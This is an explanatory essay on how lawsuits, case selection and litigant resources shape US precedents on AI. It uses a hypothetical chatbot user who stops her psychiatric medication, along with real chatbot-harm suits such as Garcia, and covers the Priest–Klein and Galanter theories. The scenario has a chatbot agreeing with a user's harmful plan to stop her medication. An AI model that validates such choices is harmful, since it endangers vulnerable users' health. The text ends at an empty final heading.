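# How litigant skill and case selection shape the court precedents that govern AI

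## How a dispute becomes a precedent

In the United States, courts make much of the law on artificial intelligence. Statutes leave open many questions the technology raises, such as who pays when a chatbot harms a user, or whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books without a licence. Judges answer these questions when they decide lawsuits, and some of their decisions become precedents, which later courts must or may follow.

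A judge who decides a case about AI is resolving a single dispute, usually between two parties, based on the facts those parties alleged or proved and the arguments their lawyers chose to make. Lawyers, companies and reporters still tend to read the decision as a general rule about AI. Very few disputes produce a rule that binds anyone else. In Bloomberg Government's *Appellate AI Litigation Explosion Hinges on Three SCOTUS Opinions* (2025), two lawyers at White & Case counted 21 AI decisions by federal trial courts in 2020 and 184 in 2024. Federal appeals courts, whose rulings do bind other courts, had issued only 27 opinions that dealt with AI in a legally relevant way since 2016.

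### One injury, step by step

Ruth Keller, 34, lives in Ohio. Every night for four months she talks to a chatbot made by a California company. The chatbot agrees that she no longer needs her psychiatric medication. She stops taking it and spends three weeks in hospital.

Keller can't begin a legal claim until she connects her hospital stay with the chatbot. She and her doctors may well attribute it to her illness. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) divides this early stage into naming (seeing that one has been injured), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking them for a remedy). One of its examples is shipyard workers who installed insulation for ten years and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when the workers stopped taking this for granted. The paper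 argues that most injuries drop out during these stages. Because no court hears of them, they can't lead to a precedent. The paper relied on a few studies from the 1970s, so we can't assume its percentages apply to chatbots, but the general pattern is hard to doubt.

Suppose Keller blames the company, and it refuses to pay. She now needs a lawyer. American lawyers who represent injured people usually take a share of the winnings instead of a fee, so a lawyer who expects the proof to cost more than that share will turn her away, and the case ends before it reaches a court. Advocacy groups take on some of these cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that one such group, Tech Justice Law, had worked with partner firms to file a dozen complaints against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before it added four more in October 2026.

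Keller's lawyer opens the case with a pleading called a complaint, which states her claims and the facts she alleges. According to *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's guide, the complaint must describe the injury, explain how the defendant caused it, show that the court has power to hear the case and ask for a remedy. Her claims would be old ones. Plaintiffs in the chatbot suits surveyed in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) rely on negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took care. The choice of claims matters a great deal because courts mostly decide only the questions the parties raise.

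The company's lawyers may try to move the case out of court. If the chatbot's terms of use require arbitration, a private hearing in place of a lawsuit, the arbitrator's decision sets no precedent. Microsoft tried to force a group of ChatGPT users into arbitration and failed, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. The judge dismissed the users' antitrust claim, so there is at least a public ruling on that claim.

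The next step is the motion to dismiss, a request to end the case because the alleged facts, even if true, would not amount to a valid claim. U.S. Courts lists another ground, lack of standing, which roughly means that the plaintiff has no concrete injury to show. The judge can end the case alone at this stage, before either side has to hand over evidence. In June 2026 a California federal judge dismissed a suit in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of taking trade secrets. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the secrets.

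If the judge refuses to dismiss, the ruling can still be useful to later courts. The best-known chatbot example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in Florida after her son died by suicide following his conversations on the Character.AI app. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the federal trial judge let claims of strict liability and negligence go ahead in 2025. She treated the chatbot as a product for those claims because the complaint attacked specific design features, and she was not prepared to hold that its output is speech that the First Amendment protects. The ruling was based on the mother's allegations, which she had not yet had to prove, so later courts can use it only as a guide to how the law would apply if such allegations were true.

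Keller could appeal a dismissal at once because it ends the case, but the company would normally have to wait until the case is over to appeal a refusal to dismiss. It can ask for an interlocutory appeal, one taken before the trial court has finished, but the judge may say no, as the judge in *Garcia* did. Judge Stephanos Bibas allowed one in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a copyright suit over the training of a legal search tool. He first found that the question of fair use (the copyright defence for some unlicensed copying) depended too much on disputed facts to settle without a trial. He then changed his mind, ruled on it himself, and allowed the early appeal because he thought the question was hard.

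Keller's case survives and enters discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence. Her lawyers can demand the company's test results and internal messages, and the company's lawyers can demand her medical history and chat logs. Discovery is slow and expensive for both sides. The lawyers who brought the main group of ChatGPT injury suits told the court to expect terabytes of data. Either side can offer to settle at any point, and judges encourage it. A settlement needs only the parties' agreement, and it makes no precedent. The evidence from discovery often stays confidential, so a later plaintiff may have to obtain it again. The ruling on the motion to dismiss normally stands after a settlement.

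If neither side gives way, the company will probably ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge grants when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute to decide. Suppose Keller's only expert cannot say whether she would have stopped her medication anyway. The judge could end the case for that reason, in a written opinion based on the record, the evidence formally before the court. Engstrom (2023), in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, writes that federal courts now have perhaps six summary judgments for every trial, whereas in 1975 trials outnumbered summary judgments by more than two to one.

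At trial, the jury decides whether the company is responsible and how much it owes, on the standard of more likely than not. Its verdict sets no legal precedent, because juries normally give no reasons and a second jury could hear the same witnesses and find the other way without either making a legal mistake. Commentators often write as if verdicts did set precedents. After a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing features that harmed young users, *The platform is the product*, an article on the law blog SCOCAblog, described the outcome as "a significant precedent" for thousands of similar suits. The case was a bellwether, meaning one tried early to show how the rest are likely to go. A bellwether verdict can change settlement offers substantially without changing the law.

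The losing side can appeal. In the federal system, three judges normally hear the case. They work from the trial record, without new witnesses, and usually explain their decision in a written opinion. The parties can still settle before the judges decide. An unpublished opinion may carry little weight. Federal appeals courts do not treat their own unpublished opinions as binding, and California's rules bar parties from citing most unpublished state opinions. Keller's hospital stay leads to a rule for other people only if she and the company do not settle and the judges publish their opinion.

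### Which courts have to follow the ruling

Federal courts have three levels, with 94 district (trial) courts at the bottom, regional courts of appeals above them and the Supreme Court at the top. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, 2025), a law school handout, gives the working rule that a court must follow the decisions of higher courts that cover its territory and will depart from its own earlier decisions only for good reason. All other decisions are persuasive, which means that a judge may adopt their reasoning if it convinces her and otherwise ignore it.

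A trial court's ruling binds no other court. The Supreme Court went further in a footnote to *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, which says that a federal trial judge's decision does not bind even that same judge in a different case. The Kansas courts cited the footnote when they declined to treat one federal judge's 2007 ruling on phone searches as binding precedent. California treats its own trial courts the same way. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a San Diego Superior Court judge wrote in a tentative ruling, quoting an earlier case, that a written trial court ruling "has no precedential value".

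State courts are a separate system and do not sit below the federal one. This matters for Keller because negligence and product liability are mostly matters of state law, and each state's highest court has the last word on that state's law. Her case could still land in federal court, since a company can usually move a large enough claim there when the two sides come from different states. (It usually cannot if the plaintiff sues in the company's home state, and Tech Justice Law has filed its OpenAI cases in California state courts.) If the federal Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, then decided that a chatbot is a product under Ohio law, federal trial courts in Ohio would have to follow that decision. But it would only be a prediction of what the Ohio Supreme Court would hold, and Ohio state judges could disregard it. The US Supreme Court can, however, settle questions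 of federal law for every court in the country. These include whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output and whether that output is covered by Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what others post.

Only part of a binding opinion binds later courts. The holding is the part the judges needed to reach their result. Anything else is dictum, which later courts may follow but need not. If the Sixth Circuit held that Keller could sue over a chatbot that encouraged her to stop taking her medication, and added that a chatbot giving reckless investment advice would be no different, the remark about investments would be dictum. Lawyers argue about where the holding ends and dictum begins. In *Federal Law, Federal Courts, and Binding and Persuasive Authority*, another handout for law students, Schafer (2018) describes ways to work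 around a precedent that seems binding. The usual one is to show that the earlier case depended on a fact missing from the new one.

Few appellate courts have ruled on chatbots, so for now judges rely mostly on persuasive authority, meaning rulings they may follow but don't have to, and those rulings differ. National Law Review contrasts a 2023 California state ruling that Facebook is more like a service than a product with a federal ruling from the same year, in which the judge examined the platforms' features one at a time. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service". A judge deciding whether it is a service or a product can now cite respectable trial rulings for either answer, and *Garcia* is influential largely because it came early.

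### Cases in groups

Keller is unlikely to be the only person with such a claim, and courts can handle similar cases together. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. If the judge certifies the class, one judgment settles the matter for every member except those who opted out, where the rules allow that. The judgment binds members because they count as parties, not because it is a precedent, so people outside the class can still sue and argue the point again. Class actions suit wrongs that affect everyone in the same way. On 13 October 2026 a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in a California federal court over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. Keller's claim fits a class action badly because so much depends on her own illness and conversations.

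For injuries like hers, courts more often use coordinated proceedings, where each suit stays separate but one judge manages them all. The federal version is called multidistrict litigation, and California's version now holds the largest group of chatbot injury cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve suits against OpenAI from four counties. OpenAI supported the request, but two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed it. The order paused further challenges to the pleadings until a coordination judge took over, and it named one district of the state's Court of Appeal to review that judge's decisions. In July, Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more.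 The cases were still pending on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026).

The lawyers who asked for coordination cited the "paucity of appellate authority" on chatbot harms and the risk of inconsistent rulings. But coordination also means that one judge decides first, for all the cases, whether ChatGPT is a product. A dozen judges working separately might have reached several answers, which an appeals court could have compared. A published opinion from the court reviewing that one judge's decision would bind trial courts across California unless another appellate district disagreed.

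Grouping cases has limits too. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that a federal judge in California made a group of writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, sue Anthropic, Google and four other AI companies separately. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* describes a single murder-suicide that led to one suit in state court and another in federal court, where the judge refused to pause the federal suit. California's procedure also can't group cases filed in other states. Bernard and Hendrix counted nine state governments suing OpenAI in their own courts on many of the same claims, eight of them with shared lawyers and long identical passages in their complaints. Those courts aren't bound by each other's rulings, so they could well disagree.

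### Selection, argument and parties

Critics and defenders of court rulings on AI often fail to distinguish which cases courts decide, how well the parties argue, and who the parties are. Which cases courts decide depends on all the exits described above. If the company settles with Keller during discovery, the first appellate ruling on chatbots and medication will come from somebody else's case, whose facts may be much weaker or stronger than hers. If Keller's case does go before a judge, the result may also depend on how her lawyer argues it. On the same facts, before the same judge, a complaint only about the chatbot's words, and not the design choices behind them, might lose a point that the mother in *Garcia* won. The parties also have different interests. A company that expects hundreds of such suits has reason to care about the legal rule as well as the amount it must pay, whereas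 Keller mostly needs her hospital costs paid.

A party's money and experience, its lawyers' skill and the selection of cases affect one another, since a rich defendant can both hire better lawyers and choose which cases to settle. But any of the three can produce the same statistic. Engstrom reports that plaintiffs won 70 percent of the civil cases litigated to judgment in federal court in 1985 and have won 40 percent or less in recent decades. Defendants may have pulled further ahead in money and experience, or their lawyers may now argue better. A different mix of cases may also be reaching judgment, and one possible cause Engstrom names is a shift towards types of claim that plaintiffs tend to lose, such as prisoners' rights suits.

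## Why the cases courts decide are not a fair sample

Part of the fall in plaintiffs' win rates comes from a changing mix of cases. Lahav and Siegelman (2019), in *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate*, estimate that the mix could explain about 60 percent of the drop in federal courts in the ten years from 1985, which leaves about 14 percentage points unexplained. Win rates also cover only the disputes that courts decide, which differ from disputes as a whole. Scholars call this difference the selection effect, and anyone who infers the state of the law from win rates has to allow for it.

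### The Priest–Klein model

Most research on the selection effect starts from Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), which asked why some disputes go to court and others settle. Both sides can usually save money by settling, so it is puzzling that anyone litigates. Priest and Klein argued that each side separately estimates the plaintiff's chances, with some error, and that sometimes the two estimates are too far apart for any settlement to suit both.

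A plaintiff will settle for any sum that leaves her at least as well off as going to court would. Her minimum is the award multiplied by her chance of winning, minus the cost of litigating, plus the cost of settling. The defendant's maximum is the award multiplied by the chance that the plaintiff wins, plus its cost of litigating, minus its cost of settling. The parties go to judgment when her minimum is higher than its maximum, which simplifies to:

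Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

Pp is the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning, and Pd is the defendant's estimate of that same chance. J is the award, C is the two sides' combined cost of litigating to judgment, and S is their combined cost of settling. The parties litigate if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than the saving from settlement, C − S, as a share of the award.

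Suppose Keller sues the chatbot company for $1 million. Litigating would cost her side $100,000 and the company $150,000, so C is $250,000. Settling would cost her side $20,000 and the company $30,000, so S is $50,000, and (C − S)/J is 0.20. If Keller puts her chance of winning at 60 percent and the company puts it at 30 percent, the 30-point gap exceeds 20 points and they litigate. She wants at least $520,000 to settle, and the company will pay at most $420,000. If the company's lawyers then raise their estimate to 45 percent, it will pay up to $570,000, and both sides would accept any settlement between $520,000 and $570,000.

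To find out which disputes produce wide gaps, Priest and Klein placed every dispute on a line by how badly the defendant behaved. The legal standard is a point on that line. Plaintiffs win every dispute on one side of it, and defendants win the rest. Neither party knows exactly where its dispute lies, so each estimates the position, with errors that follow a bell curve.

Klerman and Lee (2025) give the arithmetic in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, a review of four decades of research on the model. Suppose Keller's lawyer thinks the company's conduct fell exactly on the legal standard, while the company thinks it was more careful than that by one standard deviation, roughly the typical size of an error. Her lawyer then rates her chance at 50 percent and the company rates it at 16 percent, a gap of 34 points. If both estimates shift two standard deviations towards careful conduct, the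 two sides disagree about the facts as much as before, but her lawyer rates her chance at about 2 percent and the company at about 0.1 percent. With a gap that small, they settle or she gives up. The same thing happens with very strong claims, where both sides put the plaintiff's chance close to 100 percent.

The disputes that reach judgment cluster around the legal standard, and the cluster tightens as the parties get better at predicting outcomes. In a narrow enough band, about as many disputes fall above the standard as below it, however the whole pool of disputes is distributed, so the plaintiffs' win rate tends towards 50 percent.

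In Priest and Klein's theory, the strictness of the law does not affect the share of litigated cases that plaintiffs win. If a state made chatbot companies liable even when they had taken care, the companies would start to settle the claims that had become easy for plaintiffs to win. The claims still litigated would be the close calls under the new rule, and plaintiffs would still win about half of those. Priest and Klein concluded that nobody can tell from a win rate how strict the law is or whether it has changed.

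Priest and Klein (1984) argued from graphs and simulations that plaintiffs' win rate at trial tends toward 50 percent. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved in *The Priest-Klein Hypotheses* that the win rate approaches 50 percent as the parties' errors in judging their case shrink to zero, provided both sides have the same amount at stake and disputes are spread smoothly from weak to strong. They could prove much less for errors of ordinary size, where selection sometimes, but not always, pulls the win rate closer to 50 percent than it would be if every dispute went to court.

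In practice, the results for ordinary errors matter more than the zero-error limit. Priest and Klein thought American litigation was close to that limit, because only about 1 percent of cases went to trial and they assumed the other 99 percent settled. Many of those cases ended in rulings on motions instead. Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the United States and often at 20 percent or lower elsewhere. Priest and Klein also estimated (C − S)/J, the extra cost of trial over settlement as a share of the judgment, at one-third, because lawyers for injured people usually take a third of the winnings. But a client who owes a third either way saves nothing in fees by settling, so the fee cancels out of C − S.

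Chatbot litigation is probably further from the limit than most litigation. Lawyers have hardly any appellate rulings to go on, so their predictions are likely to be poor and to differ widely. By Priest and Klein's reasoning, more disputes should then go to judgment, including many that are not close calls.

### When one side knows more

In Priest and Klein's model, neither party knows more than the other. At about the same time, economists built models in which one party knows something the other does not. These models have largely replaced it in research on settlement. They fit Keller's position well, because before discovery the company has its test results and internal messages and she has neither.

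Suppose half of all chatbot companies know that their files contain damning warnings from their own engineers, and would lose in court 80 percent of the time. The other half have clean files and would lose 20 percent of the time. A plaintiff can't tell which kind she is suing. The award is $1 million, each side would spend $100,000 on litigating, and she can make one take-it-or-leave-it settlement offer. A company with damning files will pay up to $900,000 and a company with clean files up to $300,000. If she asks for $300,000, every company accepts. If she asks for $900,000, the companies with damning files pay and the others go to court, where she expects to clear $100,000 after costs. She then averages $500,000, so she asks for $900,000. Courts see only the companies with clean files, and plaintiffs win 20 percent of judgments, although they would have won 50 percent if every dispute had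 gone to court.

Nothing in this example pulls the win rate towards 50 percent. If the clean companies would lose 45 percent of the time, she would still ask for $900,000, and plaintiffs would win 45 percent of judgments. Shavell (1996) proved the general result that gives his paper its title, *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*. The better-informed side usually wins more often in court because it settles the cases it expects to lose. Gelbach (2016) showed that win rates far from 50 percent can arise even when both sides' beliefs are equally good and approach perfect accuracy, so the 50 percent result depends on narrower conditions than scholars had realised.

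The two accounts may each fit a different stage of a lawsuit. Waldfogel (1998), in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, found that the pattern of trials and wins matched Priest and Klein's account rather than the private-information one. In cases that judges decided before trial, however, one side won heavily, as one would expect if one side had private information. He attributed this to early rulings and settlements removing both the likely winners and the likely losers, which leaves the uncertain cases for trial. The early stage matters more for AI because the influential chatbot rulings so far, such as *Garcia*, came on motions to dismiss, when plaintiffs had seen the least of the companies' evidence.

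### When one side has more to lose

The analysis so far applies when the plaintiff stands to gain exactly what the defendant stands to lose. But for a company that expects many similar suits, a ruling against it may cost far more than the award. In 1974 Marc Galanter called parties that often litigate similar cases "repeat players". Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs win fewer than half of judgments when the defendant has more at stake, and more than half when the plaintiff does.

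An example with invented figures illustrates how strong the effect can be. Suppose that if Keller wins, she is awarded $1 million and the precedent costs the company another $20 million in other cases. If she loses, the precedent saves the company $5 million. Litigating costs her $50,000 and the company $150,000, while reaching a settlement costs nothing. Both sides agree on her chance of winning, p, so the effect does not come from differing predictions.

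In millions of dollars, Keller expects p − 0.05 from a judgment and will accept anything above that. The company expects to pay 21p if it loses, to gain 5(1 − p) if it wins, and to spend 0.15 either way. Its expected cost is therefore 21p − 5(1 − p) + 0.15, or 26p − 4.85. A settlement is possible when the company's expected cost is at least as large as Keller's expected gain:

26p − 4.85 ≥ p − 0.05, so p ≥ 4.8/25 = 0.192

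The company settles strong claims and litigates weak ones. If a claim has a 50 percent chance, the company would pay up to $8.15 million to settle and Keller would accept $450,000, so they settle. If the chance is 10 percent, the company expects to gain $2.25 million from a ruling, so it won't settle for any sum Keller would accept.

Suppose the chances of winning are spread evenly from 5 to 95 percent across the claims people bring. (Below 5 percent, a plaintiff would spend more on litigating than she could expect to win.) The average chance across all these claims is 50 percent, but courts decide only those between 5 and 19.2 percent, where the average is about 12 percent. Someone who saw only the judgments would find that plaintiffs win about one chatbot case in eight, and might well conclude that chatbots seldom harm anyone.

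The result depends heavily on the value of a favourable precedent. If winning gains the company nothing beyond this one case, its expected cost is 21p + 0.15. That is more than Keller's expected gain at every value of p, so every claim settles and courts make no law at all. Fear of a bad precedent leads the company to settle, and only the hope of a good one gives it a reason to fight. In general, settlement is possible when p is at least (G − C)/(L + G), where L is the company's further loss from an adverse precedent, G is its gain from a favourable one, and C is again the two sides' total cost of litigating. Other changes to the figures have these effects:

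| Change to the example | Claims that can settle | Share of claims judged | Average chance in judged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% and above | 16% | 12% |
| Favourable precedent worth nothing | All | 0% | No judged claims |
| Only one judgment in ten makes a precedent | 12% and above | 8% | 8.5% |
| Each settlement attracts other claims that cost the company $1 million | 23.2% and above | 20% | 14% |
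| Adverse and favourable precedents both worth $5 million | 48% and above | 48% | 26.5% |

The one-in-ten row is more realistic than the original example, since most judgments bind no other court. The copycat row includes a cost that companies often mention, which is that paying one plaintiff encourages others to sue.

The example also assumes that Keller cares only about money and is indifferent to risk. If she had urgent hospital bills, she would accept less, but the outcome would barely change. The company would still pay nothing to settle a claim with less than about an 18.7 percent chance of winning, because it expects to profit from the judgment. An advocacy group that wanted the ruling for its own sake would demand much more to settle, and some strong claims would then reach a judge.

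The least realistic assumption is that both sides agree on p. If they disagree, and the company again gains nothing from a favourable precedent, they litigate only when Keller's estimate of p is greater than 0.20 plus 21 times the company's estimate. If the company thinks she has a 2 percent chance, she must put it above 62 percent. Once the company's estimate passes about 3.8 percent, the case won't reach judgment however confident she is. Disagreement therefore sends some claims to a judge, but only those the company is almost sure it will win.

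A judge who rejects a weak claim under an established rule does not distort the law. The risk is greater when courts have yet to establish the rule, as with chatbots. The judge must then choose a rule while considering one plaintiff, perhaps one who ignored repeated warnings to ask her doctor. A rule that seems sensible for her will also govern people with much stronger claims, which the judge did not see because earlier plaintiffs with such claims settled.

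### What the evidence supports

Of Priest and Klein's claims, Klerman and Lee found the strongest support for the simplest, that litigated disputes are not a random sample. Researchers seldom learn much about settled cases, so good tests are rare. In the test that Klerman and Lee rate most highly, Studdert and Mello had experts review the files of settled and litigated medical malpractice claims and judge whether a medical error had occurred. Ten percent of the claims that involved an error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of those that did not. The parties settled the stronger claims more often, as in the Keller example.

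Another test comes from the thirteenth century, when judges for a time required jury verdicts in private prosecutions even when the parties had already settled. The share of guilty verdicts differed by 45 percentage points between settled and unsettled cases. But Klerman and Lee themselves, with Eric Helland, studied confidential records of contingent-fee cases in New York City and found that settlements closely matched what plaintiffs could have expected at trial, which suggests little or no selection.

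The 50 percent prediction has done worse. *Explaining Deviations from the Fifty-Percent Rule* (Kessler, Meites and Miller, 1996) reviewed more than twenty studies. According to the summary in *The Distribution of Sentences in Tax-Related Cases* (Estrada and Pastor, 1997), it concluded that plaintiffs win significantly less than half of tried cases and that the departures from 50 percent continue on appeal. Priest and Klein predicted 50 percent only when stakes are equal and estimates are very accurate, so this does not quite refute them. The best evidence in their favour is Waldfogel's *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1995), which found win rates very close to 50 percent where only about a tenth of cases went to trial, and rates that varied widely where trials were common. Chang and Hubbard, using about half a million Taiwanese observations,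 also reported results that strongly suggest the model is right.

Kessler and his co-authors also compared win rates across many types of case to test the explanations for departures from 50 percent against one another. Where the defendant had more at stake, the plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8 percent lower. Priest and Klein predicted a gap in this direction, but the result was only borderline significant, with a 5 to 10 percent chance that a gap so large would appear by luck. Most of the other explanations, including private information and disputes over the amount of damages instead of liability, had significant explanatory power.

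An effect of 3.8 percent is much smaller than the gap between 12 and 50 percent in the Keller example. The effect could still be much larger in the few cases where a precedent is worth many times the award, though nobody has shown that it is. Researchers can rarely observe the stakes in a single lawsuit, so they assign them to whole categories, and most suits in any category resolve no new question of law. Evidence from malpractice suits is also inconclusive. Doctors have more to lose than their patients because a finding of malpractice damages their reputation, but they also know more about what happened, and either fact would explain why patients usually lose. AI companies likewise have more to lose and know more than a plaintiff like Keller, so both theories predict that she will lose more often in court than the strength of claims like hers would suggest.

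Klerman and Lee reject Priest and Klein's strongest claim, that win rates are no evidence of what the law is or how good the claims are. Some of the evidence comes from *The Selection of Employment Discrimination Disputes for Litigation* (1995), in which Siegelman and Donohue expected discrimination claims to be weaker in recessions, because people who can't find new work are more likely to sue. Suits filed in recessions did settle more often, as Priest and Klein would predict, but plaintiffs also won fewer of those that reached judgment. If selection were as powerful as Priest and Klein supposed, the win rate would not have changed. Settlement hides only part of a change in the claims, so a change in win rates is still some evidence about the claims or the law, though it is hard to tell which.

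Appeals select cases again, and appeals produce most binding law. Estrada and Pastor studied 1,208 tax cases in Spain's courts of appeal, some of which lower tribunals had already heard. Taxpayers who lost in those tribunals typically appealed, while the government typically did not appeal its losses. Their illustration starts with 100 disputes, half strong for the taxpayer and half weak. Half of each kind go to a lower tribunal first, and the rest go directly to the appeal courts. The tribunal decides the 25 strong cases for the taxpayers, and the government does not appeal. The taxpayers lose the 25 weak cases and appeal them. The appeal courts then hear 75 disputes, 50 of them weak, and the government wins 67 percent although the original pool was evenly balanced.

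In the real data the government won only 46 percent of the time, which Estrada and Pastor attribute partly to other factors, such as a settlement scheme that kept weak income-tax claims out of court. Although they studied Spanish tax cases, the same arithmetic applies to any litigant that chooses its appeals. An AI company that loses in a trial court can pay the plaintiff to settle, leaving a ruling that sets no binding precedent, while a plaintiff who loses has little to bargain with and may as well appeal.

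### Why dismissal rates mislead

Selection also distorts comparisons over time, including the obvious test of whether courts have become harder on plaintiffs, which is whether judges grant more motions to dismiss. The best-studied example involves two Supreme Court decisions that raised the standard for complaints. Under *Conley v. Gibson* (1957), a federal judge could dismiss a complaint only if no set of facts could entitle the plaintiff to win. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) required, roughly, that the complaint allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, compared rulings from before and after these decisions and found little change in how often defendants won motions to dismiss. Supporters took this as proof that the decisions had done no harm.

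Gelbach (2012), in *Locking the Doors to Discovery?*, showed that the comparison can't support that conclusion. A stricter standard changes both how judges rule on a given complaint and which complaints they see. Defendants file motions they would not have filed before, and some plaintiffs never sue. The parties may settle disputes they would have fought under the old standard, or fight ones they would have settled.

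One of his invented examples starts with 50 motions under the old standard, of which judges grant 25. Under the new standard, ten of those plaintiffs do not sue. Judges grant 28 of the remaining 40 motions, where they would have granted 20 before, so they have become much stricter. Defendants also file 30 new motions in cases they would once have simply answered. These motions are weaker, and judges grant seven. In total, judges grant 35 of 70 motions, so the rate is still 50 percent. If they grant only three of the new motions, the rate falls to 44 percent, although the judges are just as strict as in the first version.

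Gelbach then estimated how many plaintiffs the change had hurt, using the Center's data on suits filed in 23 federal districts in two nine-month periods, from October 2005 and from October 2009. He left out suits over financial instruments, which had surged after the financial crisis, and disability suits, because Congress had changed the law. In the largest group, which excludes civil rights and employment cases, defendants filed 1,241 motions in the earlier period and won about 55 percent of them, or roughly 685. In the later period they filed 1,968 and won about 56 percent, or roughly 1,108. Even if all 685 earlier motions would have succeeded again under the new standard, that leaves about 423 successful motions, or 21.5 percent of the 1,968. The true share could be higher, because some of the plaintiffs behind the earlier 685 may have settled or not sued at all under the new standard.

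| Type of suit | Suits facing a motion, before and after | Motions defendants won, before and after | Minimum share of challenged plaintiffs worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment discrimination | 6.9% → 9.0% | 60.9% → 61.1% | 15.4% |
| Civil rights | 10.8% → 12.1% | 60.3% → 68.1% | 18.1% |
| Other suits | 3.1% → 5.0% | 55.2% → 56.3% | 21.5% |

In employment cases, defendants won their motions at almost the same rate under the new standard as before, yet Gelbach estimates that the standard hurt at least one in seven of the plaintiffs who faced a motion. The harm came from the extra motions defendants filed, which a comparison of success rates does not count.

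Gelbach's estimate assumes that the underlying disputes were much the same in both periods, but the later period followed a deep recession. If recessions bring weaker employment claims, as Siegelman and Donohue found, defendants would have filed more motions even under the old standard. A later study, *The Effects of Twombly and Iqbal*, examined nearly 2,000 cases and found only limited evidence of a major effect on plaintiffs who had lawyers. Their rates of final dismissal held steady, and patterns of filing and settlement changed little. The effects on people who represented themselves may have been large. The two studies differ on how much the decisions mattered, but Gelbach's argument against relying on the success rate alone doesn't depend on his estimate.

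Counts of AI rulings have the same defect. Suppose that judges dismissed half of the chatbot suits they considered in one year and a quarter in the next. The judges might have become more sympathetic to plaintiffs, or plaintiffs' lawyers might have read *Garcia* and begun to challenge the chatbots' design features instead of their words, or turned away clients whose chat logs looked weak. If companies settled the strongest suits before any ruling, the dismissal rate would rise again even if the judges' views had not changed. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how many people had complaints, how many sued, how often companies asked for dismissal and which suits settled before a ruling. Court records include the lawsuits and motions, but they have little information about people who never sued and usually omit settlement terms.

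## What money, experience and good lawyers change

Court records at least identify the parties, and a plaintiff like Keller usually faces an opponent with more money and far more litigation experience. Marc Galanter, an American law professor, described how those advantages help litigants in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), and most later research on the subject starts from his essay.

### Repeat players and one-shotters

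Galanter's repeat player is a party, such as an insurance company or a prosecutor, that has many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them and can afford to pursue its long-term interests. A one-shotter, such as a spouse in a divorce or someone injured in a car crash, goes to court rarely. Her claim is either too large for her to treat as routine or too small to be worth the cost of enforcing. Galanter listed the repeat player's advantages, which would apply to a chatbot company roughly as follows:

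- It expects disputes and prepares for them. The company writes the terms of service that users accept, and it decides which warnings to display and which records to keep.
- It builds up expertise and spreads the cost. One expert study of how chatbots affect people with psychiatric illness can serve in every suit.
- It gets to know court staff, officials and opposing lawyers.
- It has a reputation to protect, which makes its threats believable. If it never pays weak claims, later claimants learn not to expect money for them.
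- It can play the odds, risking a heavy loss in one case for a better average over many.
- It can lobby for favourable rules.
- It can also pursue favourable rules in court, by settling the cases likely to produce a bad precedent and fighting those likely to produce a good one.
- It can tell which rules will matter in practice, give way on the others, and spend money making sure that the useful ones take effect.

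Galanter inferred that precedent would favor repeat players because they have the most influence over which disputes lead to rulings. The earlier calculation, in which Keller's opponent had millions at stake in the precedent, uses the same idea.

Galanter did not treat repeat players and rich people as the same group. A homeless man whom the police arrest every few weeks is in court constantly and gains nothing from the experience, while a millionaire may divorce only once. A lawyer who specializes in injury claims is a repeat player even if none of her clients is, but Galanter thought this helped one-shotters only in part. She owes each client the best result in that client's own case, so she can't sacrifice one client's claim to get a better rule for the next. An insurance company can accept a loss in one case to get a better rule for later ones. Tech Justice Law can reuse its research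 and arguments from one family to the next, but each family decides whether to settle.

### Information, lawyers and merits

Galanter's essay, which is subtitled as "speculations", relies more on argument than on data. Later researchers counted wins, but wins can have several causes, as the falling win rate did. If AI companies won most of the chatbot injury cases that judges decided, it might be because they could pay for psychiatrists, engineers and surveys that showed judges more of the facts in their favour. They might instead have had better lawyers, who would have won even if both sides had had the same evidence. Or they might have had better cases, either because they had settled the bad ones or because the warnings and terms their lawyers wrote years earlier had put them in the right under the law.

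A court that suspected it lacked information could appoint its own expert. Free lawyers would help plaintiffs who argue their cases badly. Neither would help plaintiffs with weak cases, and the rulings against those plaintiffs might all be correct.

### How spending could shape a rule over time

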